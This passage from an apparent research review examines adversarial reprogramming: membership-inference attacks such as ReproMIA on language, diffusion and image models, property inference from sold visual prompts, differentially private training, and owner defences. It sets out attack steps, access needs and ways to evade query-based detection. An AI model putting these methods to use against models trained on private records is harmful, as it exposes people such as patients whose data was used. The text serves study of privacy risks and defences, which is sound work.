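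Reprogramming is hard to place in these schemes partly because of how they define harm. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as ensuring that only authorised people can modify a system, and availability as ensuring that authorised people can use it. They put reprogramming under both, although a reprogrammer does not modify the model and does not stop other customers from using it unless their queries overload the service. NIST's definition of an integrity attack fits better because it covers making a model work against its intended purpose and towards the attacker's.

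Even then, reprogramming differs from other integrity attacks in whom it affects. When someone disguises a malicious file so that a virus scanner passes it, the scanner's users rely on a false answer. A reprogrammed model's answers go only to the reprogrammer, who wanted them, and the service's other customers get the same results as before. Similarly, when an attacker has sabotaged a model during training, Microsoft rates the flaw as Critical if the model's decisions affect other people, and as Low if they affect only the attacker.

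## Can reprogramming reveal what the hidden model was trained on?

Someone who has a copy of a person's record can sometimes tell from a model's answers whether the record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. *ReproMIA* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses reprogramming to make the signs of membership easier to detect. The method works well on classifiers that have memorised their training data, but so does the best earlier attack. The largest reported gains on language models come from a benchmark in which the training texts are older than the other texts, and little of the gain remains when the two groups match. Learning the program also requires more access than an ordinary customer has.

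In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has the record, so the harm comes from learning what it has in common with the other training records. UBC's *Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a model trained on patients with a rare disease, where membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the attack and tested it on models trained with Google's and Amazon's cloud services, also warned about hospital records. A reprogramming program can leak information too, but about the reprogrammer's examples rather than the model owner's.

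### How to measure an attack

An attack gives each record a score and flags every record above a chosen threshold as a member of the training set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags.

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with the threshold set to give an FPR of 1 per cent. The attack flags 10 non-members. If the TPR is 40 per cent, it also flags 400 members, so 98 per cent of the flagged records are members. If the TPR is 2 per cent, it flags only 20 members, and a third of the flagged records are mistakes. Random guessing at the same FPR would flag about 10 of each.

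The result also depends on how rare members are. If the same 1,000 members were mixed with 100,000 non-members, the stronger attack would flag 400 members and 1,000 non-members, so most of the flagged people would not be in the training data.

Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50 per cent. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average measures can hide whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence, and recommends measuring the TPR at a very low FPR.

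In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, on a ResNet-18 image classifier, an attack that uses only the model's loss had an AUC of 97.9 per cent, close to ReproMIA's 99.0. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, however, the loss-based attack found 6.6 per cent of the training set's members, while ReproMIA found 70.4 per cent.

### A program that separates members from non-members

The attacker starts with some records whose membership is already known, called shadow data. In the main tests on language models, about 50 were enough. The attacker then looks for the program δ that maximises

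F(δ) = average of Φ( f(x + δ), f(z + δ) )

Here f is the frozen model, x is a shadow member and z is a shadow non-member. The function Φ is large when the model's output for x looks more like its output for a training record than its output for z does. To test a new record, the attacker adds the finished program to it, queries the target model and compares the score with a threshold. This is reprogramming with two target classes, "member" and "non-member".

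For language models, the program is a list of learned vectors placed in front of the text. The score depends on how well the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability that the model gives to the actual token, the token's score is

(log p − μ)/s

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary. ReproMIA averages the lowest 20 per cent of these scores, because most models can predict common words, but a model that has memorised a text may also expect its unusual ones. An earlier attack, Min-K%++, uses essentially the same score without a program.

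Training minimises log(1 + c · S_non/S_mem), where S_mem and S_non are the scores of a member and a non-member and c is a constant. With c = 1, a member score of 2 and a non-member score of 1 give a loss of 0.41. If the program raises the member's score to 4, the loss falls to 0.22. Huang and colleagues train on the hardest cases, the members with the lowest scores and the non-members with the highest.

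Diffusion models create pictures by removing noise step by step. Here the program is a faint pattern added to the picture. The attacker gets the model's noise estimate for the picture, uses it to make a noisier version, and then gets a second estimate. The two estimates tend to agree more closely for training pictures, and the program increases the disagreement for other pictures.

In the version for classifiers, the score is based on the probability of the correct class. The attacker uses a reference model trained on other data to adjust the score for each picture's difficulty. A small network then uses the adjusted score to predict whether the picture was in the hidden model's training data.

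### Why a program might widen the gap

Huang and colleagues support the method with arguments about curvature, gradients and information. In all three, they assume that the model has memorised its training data to some degree.

The curvature argument starts from an approximation for a small program:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

L is the loss, g is its gradient and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around x. For a memorised record, g is close to zero and the curvature is low, so the program changes the loss very little. Suppose g is zero for both a member and a non-member, and the curvature along δ is 1 for the member and 10 for the non-member. A program of length 0.5 then adds 0.125 to the member's loss and 1.25 to the non-member's.

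They prove that the average difference in curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of H, is at least

σ²α/(K − 1) − (2Bρ + 2S² + 2B)ε

K is the number of possible outputs, ε the average training loss and ρ the test loss divided by the training loss. σ and S are lower and upper limits on how strongly the outputs respond to the input. B limits how quickly that response changes, and α measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities on non-members. The proof assumes that α rises with overfitting, which is doubtful because overfitted classifiers are often confidently wrong.

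The bound is also useless for language models. Two lemmas in the proof imply that α is at most 2ρε, and S cannot be smaller than σ, so the bound can be positive only if ρ is greater than K − 1. A ten-class classifier with almost no training loss could satisfy this, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its test loss would have to be tens of thousands of times its training loss. The approximation also treats the program as a small change to the input, while the language version puts new vectors in front of the input.

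The gradient argument is about which direction training moves the program. Members and non-members each contribute part of the gradient of F, and Huang and colleagues prove that the non-members' part is larger if the model overfits enough. The program should therefore mainly disrupt the model's answers on non-members. But the proof assumes that scores hardly respond to changes in the output for members and do respond for non-members, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof also compares the sizes of gradients for separate records, whereas training follows their average, in which gradients can cancel. Zheng and colleagues found such cancellation in ordinary programs.

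According to the information argument, the score is more informative about membership with the best program than without one. The proof assumes equal numbers of members and non-members, and scores that follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these assumptions, a program can only move the two averages apart. When the averages are one standard deviation apart, the AUC is 76 per cent and the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent is 9 per cent. At two standard deviations, these rise to 92 and 37 per cent.

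Huang and colleagues' own results on the language model LLaMA-30B don't fit the assumption of equal spread, because the program narrowed the spread of the members' scores and widened that of the non-members'. They argue that the conclusion holds for other distributions too, but their extension still assumes that the program only shifts the scores. The argument also depends on the program better separating members from non-members among the records under test, and a program learned from 50 examples may do so only for those 50.

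### How much access the attack needs

None of the three versions is fully black-box. Huang and colleagues optimise the program with gradients and do not describe a way to learn it from queries alone. They acknowledge that the attack needs logits or loss values and would probably weaken if a service returned only its top labels.

Using the language program requires an interface that accepts vectors in place of words and returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The diffusion version needs the model's internal noise estimates, but customers of an image generator normally receive only the finished picture. Both programs therefore require grey-box access even after training.

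The classifier version comes closest to a black-box attack. An attacker could train a substitute, or shadow model, use its exact gradients to learn the program, and then send altered pictures to the target as an ordinary customer. This would work only if the target returned a score for the correct class and the program worked on both models.

Estimating gradients from queries would be difficult for the language version even with a suitable interface. For LLaMA-13B, the program has 80 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, or 409,600 numbers in total. With the 25 random directions that BAR used for the autism task, the error in each gradient estimate would typically be about 128 times as long as the gradient itself.

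Huang and colleagues tested only models that they trained themselves or downloaded, so their results do not show that the attack works on a commercial model behind an interface. The attacker also has to know some of the examples in the training data beforehand, which is difficult when the owner keeps that data secret.

### The reported gains

The table compares ReproMIA with the next-best method in each group of tests. All figures are averages in per cent, and the TPR is measured at an FPR of 1 per cent.

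| Target models and test data | Runner-up | AUC, runner-up | AUC, ReproMIA | TPR, runner-up | TPR, ReproMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, WikiMIA | ReCaLL | 87.5 | 92.8 | 16.8 | 27.5 |
| Five language models, MIMIR | Min-K%++ | 54.6 | 55.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| DDPM diffusion models, small pictures | PIAN | 88.6 | 92.6 | 27.2 | 32.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, web pictures | SecMI | 72.4 | 76.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 |
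| Seven image classifiers | LDC-MIA | 87.6 | 88.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 |

In their summary, Huang and colleagues report average gains for language models of 5.25 percentage points in AUC and 10.68 in TPR, but these figures cover only WikiMIA. On MIMIR, the AUC gain was 0.6 points. The summary's figures for diffusion models, 3.70 points in AUC and 12.40 in TPR, cover only Stable Diffusion. On the DDPM models, the gains were 4.07 and 5.40 points.

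The MIMIR row shows averages calculated from the individual results, because the AUC averages printed in the paper cannot be right. For one attack on the smallest model, the seven AUCs range from 49.3 to 65.2, but the printed average is 39.0.

### Old texts and new texts

WikiMIA tests whether an attack can tell which Wikipedia articles were in a language model's training data. The articles in the training data (members) are about events before 2017, and the others (non-members) are about events after the start of 2023. An attack can therefore succeed by recognising newer subjects, even if the model has memorised nothing.

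*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how easy this is with attacks that never query a model. One flags a text as a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. At an FPR of 5 per cent, it found 52.3 per cent of members. A classifier that only counts words, trained on 80 per cent of the texts and tested on the rest, found 94.7 per cent. ReproMIA's averages at the same FPR were 49.5, 58.5 and 64.5 per cent for texts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. The test sets may differ, but an attack with access to the model should not do worse than one without it.

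ReproMIA learns from labelled examples, so its program could pick up the difference in date between members and non-members during training. The labelled examples seem to come from WikiMIA. When Huang and colleagues varied the amount of shadow data for 128-token texts, nearly all the published true-positive rates fit a test set with one fewer member for each shadow record added, from 101 members with 10 shadow records to 31 with 80. This would happen if they took the shadow members from a pool of 111 and tested on the rest. Most of the attacks in their comparison don't learn from labelled members.

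With 50 shadow records, only 61 members remain for testing. If there are about as many non-members, a 1 per cent false positive rate means that none of them can be misclassified as members, so one high-scoring non-member can change the true positive rate a great deal. On LLaMA-30B, increasing the program from 20 to 30 vectors cut the true positive rate from 44 to 20 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also tried twelve program lengths on four of the models. The length that matches the main result varies between models, but it always gave the highest or second-highest TPR of the twelve. If they chose these lengths using the same 61 members, the main results are too optimistic.

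MIMIR is the only language test that controls for dates, because it takes members and non-members from the same seven sources, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. ReproMIA's results on it are close to guessing except on GitHub, where every attack does better and ReproMIA is not the best. On the largest model, its TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent was between 1.2 and 2.7 per cent on the other six sources. Huang and colleagues call the gains on this benchmark substantial, but on the smallest model all fourteen of ReproMIA's published results are identical to those of Min-K%++, as if the program had no effect.

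The problem with dates could also arise in a real attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers can easily get non-members by using data created after the model was trained. But a program trained on old members and new non-members may only learn to distinguish old data from new, so it could wrongly flag an old hospital record as a member when the owner never used it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further and argues that measuring how well any attack works in practice requires non-members from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers can meet this condition when developers publish their training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of open language models, and matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. A classifier that only counted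 words then did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

They tested 18 other attacks, but not ReproMIA. The best averaged an AUC of 68 per cent. ReCaLL, the runner-up to ReproMIA on WikiMIA, fell to 46 per cent, and Min-K%++ reached 56. Attacks that learned from labelled examples generally did worse when the test texts came from a different source. The best of them dropped from 68 to 61 per cent, so a program trained on one kind of text may not work on another.

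On the largest OLMo 2 model, the best attacks almost perfectly separated school mathematics problems in the training data from similar problems outside it. Membership inference on language models is therefore possible for some data, but no one has shown that reprogramming makes it much easier.

### Pictures and overfitted classifiers

Huang and colleagues trained the DDPM models themselves for 800,000 steps, using 128 pictures per step. That is about 2,000 passes through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, or more if they held some back as non-members. So much repetition encourages memorisation. ReproMIA's gains on these models are moderate but consistent.

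The Stable Diffusion results are harder to trust. The model was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web pictures. Huang and colleagues pair LAION-5B with COCO, a set of photographs of everyday objects, which suggests that the non-members came from COCO. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) calls this kind of difference a source mismatch and warns that an attack may detect where a picture came from instead of whether the model was trained on it.

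An earlier benchmark, LAION-MI, was designed to avoid such differences, and the best published attack on it found only 2.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In Huang and colleagues' test, even the simplest attack found 13 to 15 per cent, so their test set may have been much easier. Testing ReproMIA on LAION-MI would help, but that benchmark is imperfect too, since Das and colleagues could still find 8.9 per cent of its members from the captions alone.

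For the classifiers, Huang and colleagues held back part of the same dataset as non-members, which largely avoids these problems. But all seven classifiers were badly overfitted, with at least 99.98 per cent accuracy on their training pictures and between 36.8 and 77.8 per cent on test pictures. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) had already linked overfitting to leaks of this kind. ReproMIA and the runner-up, LDC-MIA, both did best on the two classifiers with the lowest test accuracy.

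On average, the program raised AUC by half a point and TPR by two points. Huang and colleagues list LiRA, the leading attack at very low FPRs, among their baselines but omit it from their results tables for classifiers. They also present ReproMIA as the first active approach, although *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) had already optimised queries to reveal membership.

These results still matter for medical models, which are often trained on small sets of sensitive records and can easily memorise them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of test loss to training loss. An owner can calculate this ratio before offering a model to customers, without running an attack.

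### Defences in the ReproMIA tests

Huang and colleagues added random noise to the language models' outputs. On LLaMA-30B, strong noise reduced the AUC from 98.8 to 90.9 per cent and the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent from 59 to 30 per cent. On OPT-66B, moderate noise raised the TPR from 21 to 39 per cent, probably because the test set was small rather than because of a real benefit of noise. Smoothing the inputs to an image classifier had little effect until it also reduced the classifier's accuracy.

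The researchers also tested ReproMIA against DP-SGD, a training method that provides differential privacy by limiting each record's influence and adding noise. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the strictest setting cut ReproMIA's AUC from 81.3 to 53.5 per cent, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from 77.8 to 43.1 per cent. Without the added noise, the method has no formal privacy guarantee, but it still reduced the AUC to 60.7 per cent and left the classifier 64.8 per cent accurate. DP-SGD was much less effective on the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, where the AUC stayed above 91 per cent at every setting they tried.

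## What happens to the data used to write the program?

Other people can learn about the reprogrammer's examples in two ways. The owner of the service receives every picture sent to it, and anyone who later gets a copy of the program may be able to work out something about the pictures used to write it. AReS reduces the first risk because new pictures never leave the reprogrammer's computer. The second risk seems to be greatest when the training set is small, which is also when it is hardest to train a program with a guarantee of privacy.

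### What the owner of the service receives

BAR's mask keeps the program out of the middle of the picture, so the owner can crop the central 200 by 200 pixels and have the brain picture just as the reprogrammer prepared it. The owner also gets a copy of the program, which is the frame around that picture.

Tsai and colleagues used scans from a public collection, so their tests on Clarifai and Custom Vision disclosed no private data. A hospital that used its own patients' scans would be disclosing private data to the service. In one of the Clarifai runs, the service received each scan about 26 times. The repeats add little to the exposure, because the scan in the middle of the picture is the same every time and one copy is enough to reveal it. A bigger problem is that once the program is in use, the service also receives every new patient's scan.

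The table compares BAR with two other methods. The satellite figures come from the LLaVA tests by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, and those for BAR and BlackVIP are approximate.

| Method | Task and model | Queries per training picture | New pictures sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Autism, Custom Vision | 11 | Yes |
| BAR | Autism, Clarifai | about 26 | Yes |
| BAR | Satellite images, LLaVA | about 6,000 | Yes |
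| BlackVIP | Satellite images, LLaVA | about 60,000 | Yes |
| AReS | Satellite images, LLaVA | 1 | No |

Suppose a clinic trains on 930 scans and then tests 10,000 patients. The model's owner receives scans of 10,930 people with BAR and 930 with AReS. AReS doesn't protect the people in the training set any better, because a single query reveals the whole picture. Adding unlabelled pictures to the priming step improves accuracy but reveals more people's pictures to the owner. The one-pass method of Li, Ansari and colleagues, like AReS, sends each training picture once, but it also has to send every new picture to the service to get its scores.

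The diagnoses stay with the reprogrammer, who calculates the loss locally. But a working program makes the service score people with autism differently from people without it. The service's owner could use these scores to sort the pictures into two groups, but would have to guess which group was which. At an accuracy of around 70 per cent, many pictures would also be in the wrong group.

A reprogrammer could also scramble the pixels of every picture in the same secret order before sending it. Elsayed and colleagues found that scrambling handwritten digits hardly affected reprogramming with exact gradients. But scrambling would be a weak way to hide patients' data. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so an owner with enough pictures could probably work out the order.

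*Reprogrammable Federated Learning* (2024), a patent application for training programs across several organisations, says that clinical scans can be "highly regulated". In the United States, the HIPAA rules generally require a hospital to sign a special contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. European data-protection law requires a similar contract and a specific legal ground for using health data, such as the patient's explicit consent. Neither set of rules covers properly anonymised data, but removing the name from a scan may not anonymise it. These duties begin with the first transfer, so a hospital needs the same permissions whether it sends its training pictures once or 26 times.

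### What a program reveals about its training set

Sharing or selling a program after training can also leak information about the data used to write it. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) consider a company that trains programs on private data and sells them to customers. In their example, a medical researcher who wants to detect COVID-19 in CT scans buys a program, adds it to the scans and runs a pretrained model locally. The researcher's scans stay private, but the program may reveal something about the company's data.

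The attacker is an ordinary customer who has the program, the label mapping and a copy of the pretrained model. Wu and colleagues first tested property inference, in which the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set. An attacker might, for example, embarrass the company by showing that its data include few people from minority groups. The attack has four steps.

1. Collect pictures similar to the company's.
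2. Draw many training sets from them, with known sizes and known shares of men and young people, and train a program on each. These are the shadow programs.
3. Treat each shadow program as a picture, and train an image classifier to recognise, say, whether 30 or 70 per cent of the people in its training set were men.
4. Give the classifier the company's program.

Wu and colleagues trained 2,000 shadow programs for each dataset and tested the attack on 400 others, made from separate pictures. Every program was a frame 30 pixels wide. Three of the datasets contain faces (CelebA, UTKFace and AFAD), and the fourth is CIFAR-10. The first five rows of the table give the lowest accuracy across three pretrained models, and the last two give results for ResNet-18 alone. All figures are percentages.

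| What the attacker has to decide | Dataset | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or 2,000 training pictures | All four | 100 | 50 |
| 30 or 70 per cent men | CelebA | 93 | 50 |
| 30 or 70 per cent young | CelebA | 81 | 50 |
| 30 or 70 per cent men | UTKFace | 80.5 | 50 |
| 30 or 70 per cent young | UTKFace | 81.75 | 50 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent men | CelebA | 90.25 | 20 |
| One of six sizes from 500 to 2,000 | CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 17 |

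The classifier may have scored perfectly on size by detecting the amount of training instead of anything about the pictures. Every program in these tests trained for 50 passes through its data, so one with 2,000 pictures received four times as many updates as one with 500. If this explanation is right, a company could hide the size of its training set by using the same number of updates for every program.

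That would not explain the results for men and young people, which Wu and colleagues tested with both sizes mixed together. However, these attacks depend on better inside knowledge. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the shadow programs came from a different dataset, and it fell sharply when they came from a different pretrained model. The attack otherwise requires fairly little. On CelebA, 400 shadow programs worked nearly as well as 2,000, and they did not have to be trained for the same number of passes as the target.

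### Who was in the training set

Wu and colleagues also tried membership inference on individual pictures. The attacker adds the program to a picture, runs the model and measures how confident and correct the answer is. If the result passes a threshold set using one shadow program, the attacker concludes that the picture was in the training data. The researchers trained each target program on 2,000 pictures for 1,000 passes. The best attack correctly classified 93 per cent of the pictures from AFAD, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wu and colleagues mainly report accuracy, not the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

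The simplest version needs no shadow program. The attacker flags a picture if the program classifies it correctly. When half the candidates are members, the attack's accuracy is

½ + ½ · (training accuracy − test accuracy)

Suppose a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of its training pictures and 40 per cent of new ones. An attack that assumes every correctly classified picture came from the training set would be right about 90 per cent of the training pictures and 60 per cent of the new ones. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 75 per cent of the time. If the program did equally well on both, the attack would do no better than guessing at random.

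Overfitting helps the more elaborate attacks too. Across the tests, the gap between training and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the attack's success. Programs leaked more with more training passes, up to about 500, and usually leaked less with more data. On CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 pictures cut the best attack's accuracy from 86.6 to 64 per cent. People use reprogramming because they have few examples, so their programs may be among the most exposed.

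Unlike property inference, these attacks don't need pictures similar to those used to write the program. A threshold learned from faces still gave about 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The shadow-based attacks were less reliable when the pretrained model was different, and in some combinations they did no better than guessing. The simplest attack still worked, because it only checks whether the program gives the right answer.

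### Why a small program can still leak

The program in these tests has 69,840 adjustable values, equal to 0.08 per cent of the number of weights in the largest of the three pretrained models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one would naturally expect such a small program to compress its training data heavily and leak little of it.

But the program's size should be compared with the number of training pictures, not the number of weights in the model. With 2,000 training pictures, the program has about 35 values for each picture, and with 500 it has 140. A program can also reveal that a picture was used without storing it, if the model's confidence is slightly higher on training pictures than on others.

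Property inference needs even less information, since the attacker wants only one fact about the whole set. Each training step adjusts the program according to an average over a batch of pictures. If most of the people pictured are men, pictures of men influence nearly every step, and their effect builds up over training.

### Adding noise to the finished program

The company could add random noise to a program before selling it. This worked fairly well against membership inference. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 made every attack little better than guessing, even when the attacker knew about the noise and added it to the shadow program too. With that much noise, the program's accuracy was 41.4 per cent, and raising the standard deviation to 0.8 cut it to 29.7 per cent.

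The same defence failed against property inference. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 stopped an attacker who did not expect it on CelebA and UTKFace, but it badly damaged the programs. In one test, increasing the noise lowered a program's accuracy from 33.95 to 10.55 per cent on a task where guessing would score 12.5. An attacker who trained on noisy shadow programs lost little accuracy at a noise level of 1, and could still recognise the size of the training set at a level of 5.

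This is probably because a fact about the whole training set leaves small traces all over the program. Suppose having more men in the training set shifts each of the 69,840 values by 0.02, up or down in a fixed pattern, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could detect the shift in a single value. But if the attacker flips the sign of the values that shift down and then adds up all the values, the shifts total about 1,400, while the noise partly cancels and typically adds up to about 264.

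Even without noise, 34 per cent accuracy is poor for a product. Wu and colleagues used a fixed, arbitrary label mapping and say that programs cannot yet rival fine-tuned models. A better mapping could change how much a program overfits, so programs that someone would pay for might leak either more or less than these.

### Programs learned from queries

Wu and colleagues used exact gradients to learn all their programs. No one seems to have published an attack on programs learned from queries alone, so the risk for BAR or BlackVIP has to be inferred.

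BAR's cheapest runs probably leak little about individuals. Training on Custom Vision used each scan only once, which leaves little chance to overfit. Longer training could be riskier.

Earlier researchers suggested that the noise in estimated gradients might itself protect privacy. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that no estimator in the broad class it covers is differentially private unless more noise is added. The reprogrammer picks a direction at random, but the slope along it is calculated from the data. For example, if the slope is −0.20 with a certain patient in the batch and −0.19 without, anyone who knows the direction and sees the estimate can tell whether that patient was included.

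Property inference would be expensive for an outsider, who has to train hundreds of shadow programs on the same hidden model. BAR's best Custom Vision run cost $20.46, so 400 shadow programs at that price would cost $8,184. Membership inference needs only one query per picture if the attacker just checks whether the program gives the right answer. The owner of the service could train shadow programs at little cost, but doesn't need to because it has already received the pictures.

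AReS is closer to the conditions Wu and colleagues tested, because it learns its program with exact gradients on a downloaded model. A clinic that used AReS to avoid sending new patients' scans to the service could still expose the people whose data trained the program if it published that program.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Chen (2023), in *Improving Accuracy-Privacy Tradeoff via Model Reprogramming*, gives the standard definition of differential privacy. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results,

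Pr( A(D) in S ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( A(D′) in S ) + δ

A is the training procedure, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often 0.00001. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If S is the set of all programs that would lead an attacker to flag a particular person as a member of the training set, the formula limits the attack's true positive rate to e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1.04 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the true positive rate can be at most 2.8 per cent. With ε = 20, the multiplier is about 485 million, so the formula rules out almost nothing. Even a small ε does not hide the share of men in a training set, because adding or removing one person barely changes it.

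DP-SGD, the training method that Huang and colleagues tested against ReproMIA, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every parameter. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the limit on each gradient stays the same. The noise for a program with 69,840 values is therefore about 35 times shorter than the noise for all 86.6 million weights of the large model in Wu and colleagues' tests. This is the main argument that programs should be easier to train privately.

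However, when Wu and colleagues tried DP-SGD, they struggled to keep the programs useful even at ε = 20. They suspect their training sets were too small. That would fit how DP-SGD works, because noise of a given size does less harm when it is added to the sum of more people's gradients.

Huzaifa Arif, Alex Gittens and Pin-Yu Chen had more success with *Reprogrammable-FL* (2023), which applies DP-SGD to federated learning. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their records. The patent application describes a round of training in which a server sends every hospital the current program and output layer. Each hospital updates them on its own patients' records with DP-SGD, and the server averages the results and tracks how much of the privacy budget has been used.

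Li, Tsai and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring the Benefits of Visual Prompting in Differential Privacy* that this method reached 87.55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1.04. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, far more than Wu and colleagues used. The patent application gives results for three datasets, with privacy budgets of 1.04, 1.96 and 5.29. On each dataset, reprogramming was more accurate than training from scratch or fine-tuning all or part of the model.

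The small size of the program cannot fully explain these results, because partial fine-tuning trained even fewer values and still did worse. Reprogramming also involved training an output layer in this study, whereas Wu and colleagues used a fixed label mapping. The method requires white-box access, since every hospital has a copy of the frozen model. A hospital could not use it as described with a model available only through a commercial interface.

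A later method, *Federated Reprogramming Knowledge Distillation for Medical Image Classification* (2026), keeps a large medical model on the server and gives each hospital a small one to train. It beat other federated methods on three sets of medical images. It was designed mainly to save memory and computation, and it relies on keeping records at each hospital for privacy. According to the patent application, this is not enough on its own, because attackers can use the parameters that hospitals exchange to infer whether a record was used in training.

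### Letting a thousand programs vote

Li, Tsai and colleagues avoid adding noise to the training of programs. Their method, Prom-PATE, divides the private pictures into as many as 1,000 separate groups and trains a program and an output layer on each group in the ordinary way. For CIFAR-10, that leaves 50 pictures per program. The programs then vote on the labels of public pictures that have none. If n_j is the number of votes for class j, the method accepts a picture only if

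max n_j + noise ≥ T

where T is a threshold. It then adds fresh noise to each count and takes the class with the highest total as the label. Finally, it trains a separate model, the student, on the public pictures and these labels.

Each private picture belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 800 programs vote for "ship", removing one person's picture might lower the count to 799, and noise with a standard deviation of 50 easily hides the difference.

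The student reached 97.07 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1.019. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, when Li, Tsai and colleagues changed the voters or the student but kept ε almost the same.

| Voters | Pretrained student | Student trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogrammed models | 97.1 | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuned models | 96.1 | 76.9 |
| Models trained from scratch | 49.0 | 32.5 |

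Pretraining accounts for most of the accuracy. The paper first compares reprogramming's 97.1 per cent with fine-tuning's 76.9 per cent, but the two student models had different starting points. With the same kind of student, reprogramming leads by one or five percentage points, depending on the comparison. The test used 1,000 pictures, so the one-point lead could be chance. Li, Tsai and colleagues also report that another group's private classifier reached 96.7 per cent at ε = 1 without reprogramming.

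As in other experiments, the output mapping was essential. When a random one-to-one label mapping replaced the learned layer, the student's accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent, because most of the labels that won the vote were wrong.

Prom-PATE's lead over fine-tuning was larger on a medical task, recognising eight types of blood cell under a microscope. It reached 69.93 per cent accuracy and fine-tuned voters 61.33, both with a privacy budget (ε) just under 2. *Reprogrammable-FL* scored 63.45 with a similar budget, but the comparison favours Prom-PATE, whose ε was calculated from the private votes and could itself reveal something about them. A corrected calculation raises Prom-PATE's ε to 2.52, while that of *Reprogrammable-FL* stays at 1.97.

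A hospital may find Prom-PATE hard to use. The method needs many private pictures to divide among the voters, and its accuracy was only 59.2 per cent with 100 programs. That test was unusually harsh, because the threshold was 430 votes, which 100 programs could reach only with the help of noise. The method also needs public pictures of the same kind. For CIFAR-10, these came from the benchmark's own test set, but a hospital might have no scans it could use so freely.

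The privacy guarantee covers only the student. Li, Tsai and colleagues train the 1,000 programs without any protection, so the company or hospital has to keep them secret and release only the student. A more recent paper, *VP-NTK* (2025), explores using visual prompts to generate artificial data with differential privacy, but describes the benefits found so far as preliminary.

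## Can an owner detect or prevent it?

An owner can make black-box reprogramming harder by looking for near-identical queries, because training a program usually means sending the same pictures many times with tiny changes. Zheng and colleagues tested a detector that does this, and an attacker would have lost one account every 59 queries. It would miss newer methods that send each picture only once. Most other measures make the service worse for honest customers, and researchers have tested few of them against reprogramming. An owner who charges for queries may even profit from a reprogrammer, so a defence can easily do more harm than it prevents.

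### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. The owner adds altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. When Elsayed and colleagues tested this against reprogramming in 2018, it made almost no difference. A program for handwritten digits reached 97.52 per cent accuracy on an adversarially trained Inception V3, compared with 97.53 per cent on the ordinary version. The adversarially trained model may have taken slightly more work to reprogram, since they trained its program on about 30 million images instead of 24 million.

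Adversarial training may have failed to prevent reprogramming because it usually prepares a model for small alterations, and a program can be large. The protection may also apply only to the kind of picture in the original training set, and digits are very different from photographs.

Newer results are less clear-cut. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, used exact gradients to reprogram ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models. On a ResNet-50 with iterative label mapping, adversarial training cut the program's accuracy from 53.9 to 17.6 per cent on traffic signs, from 38.9 to 11.5 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and from 26.2 to 17.7 on flowers. They treated the loss as a problem to solve, since they were not looking for a defence. Their remedy, merging source labels into larger groups, raised accuracy on traffic signs only to 19.5 per cent.

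The tasks may explain part of the difference, because handwritten digits are easy to classify and leave little room for a defence to show an effect. The adversarial training in 2018 also seems to have been mild, since it lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.4 percentage points. Stronger training reduces accuracy more for honest customers. In one test on CIFAR-10, training that made 57 per cent of adversarial examples fail also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by seven percentage points.

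### Switching between versions of the model

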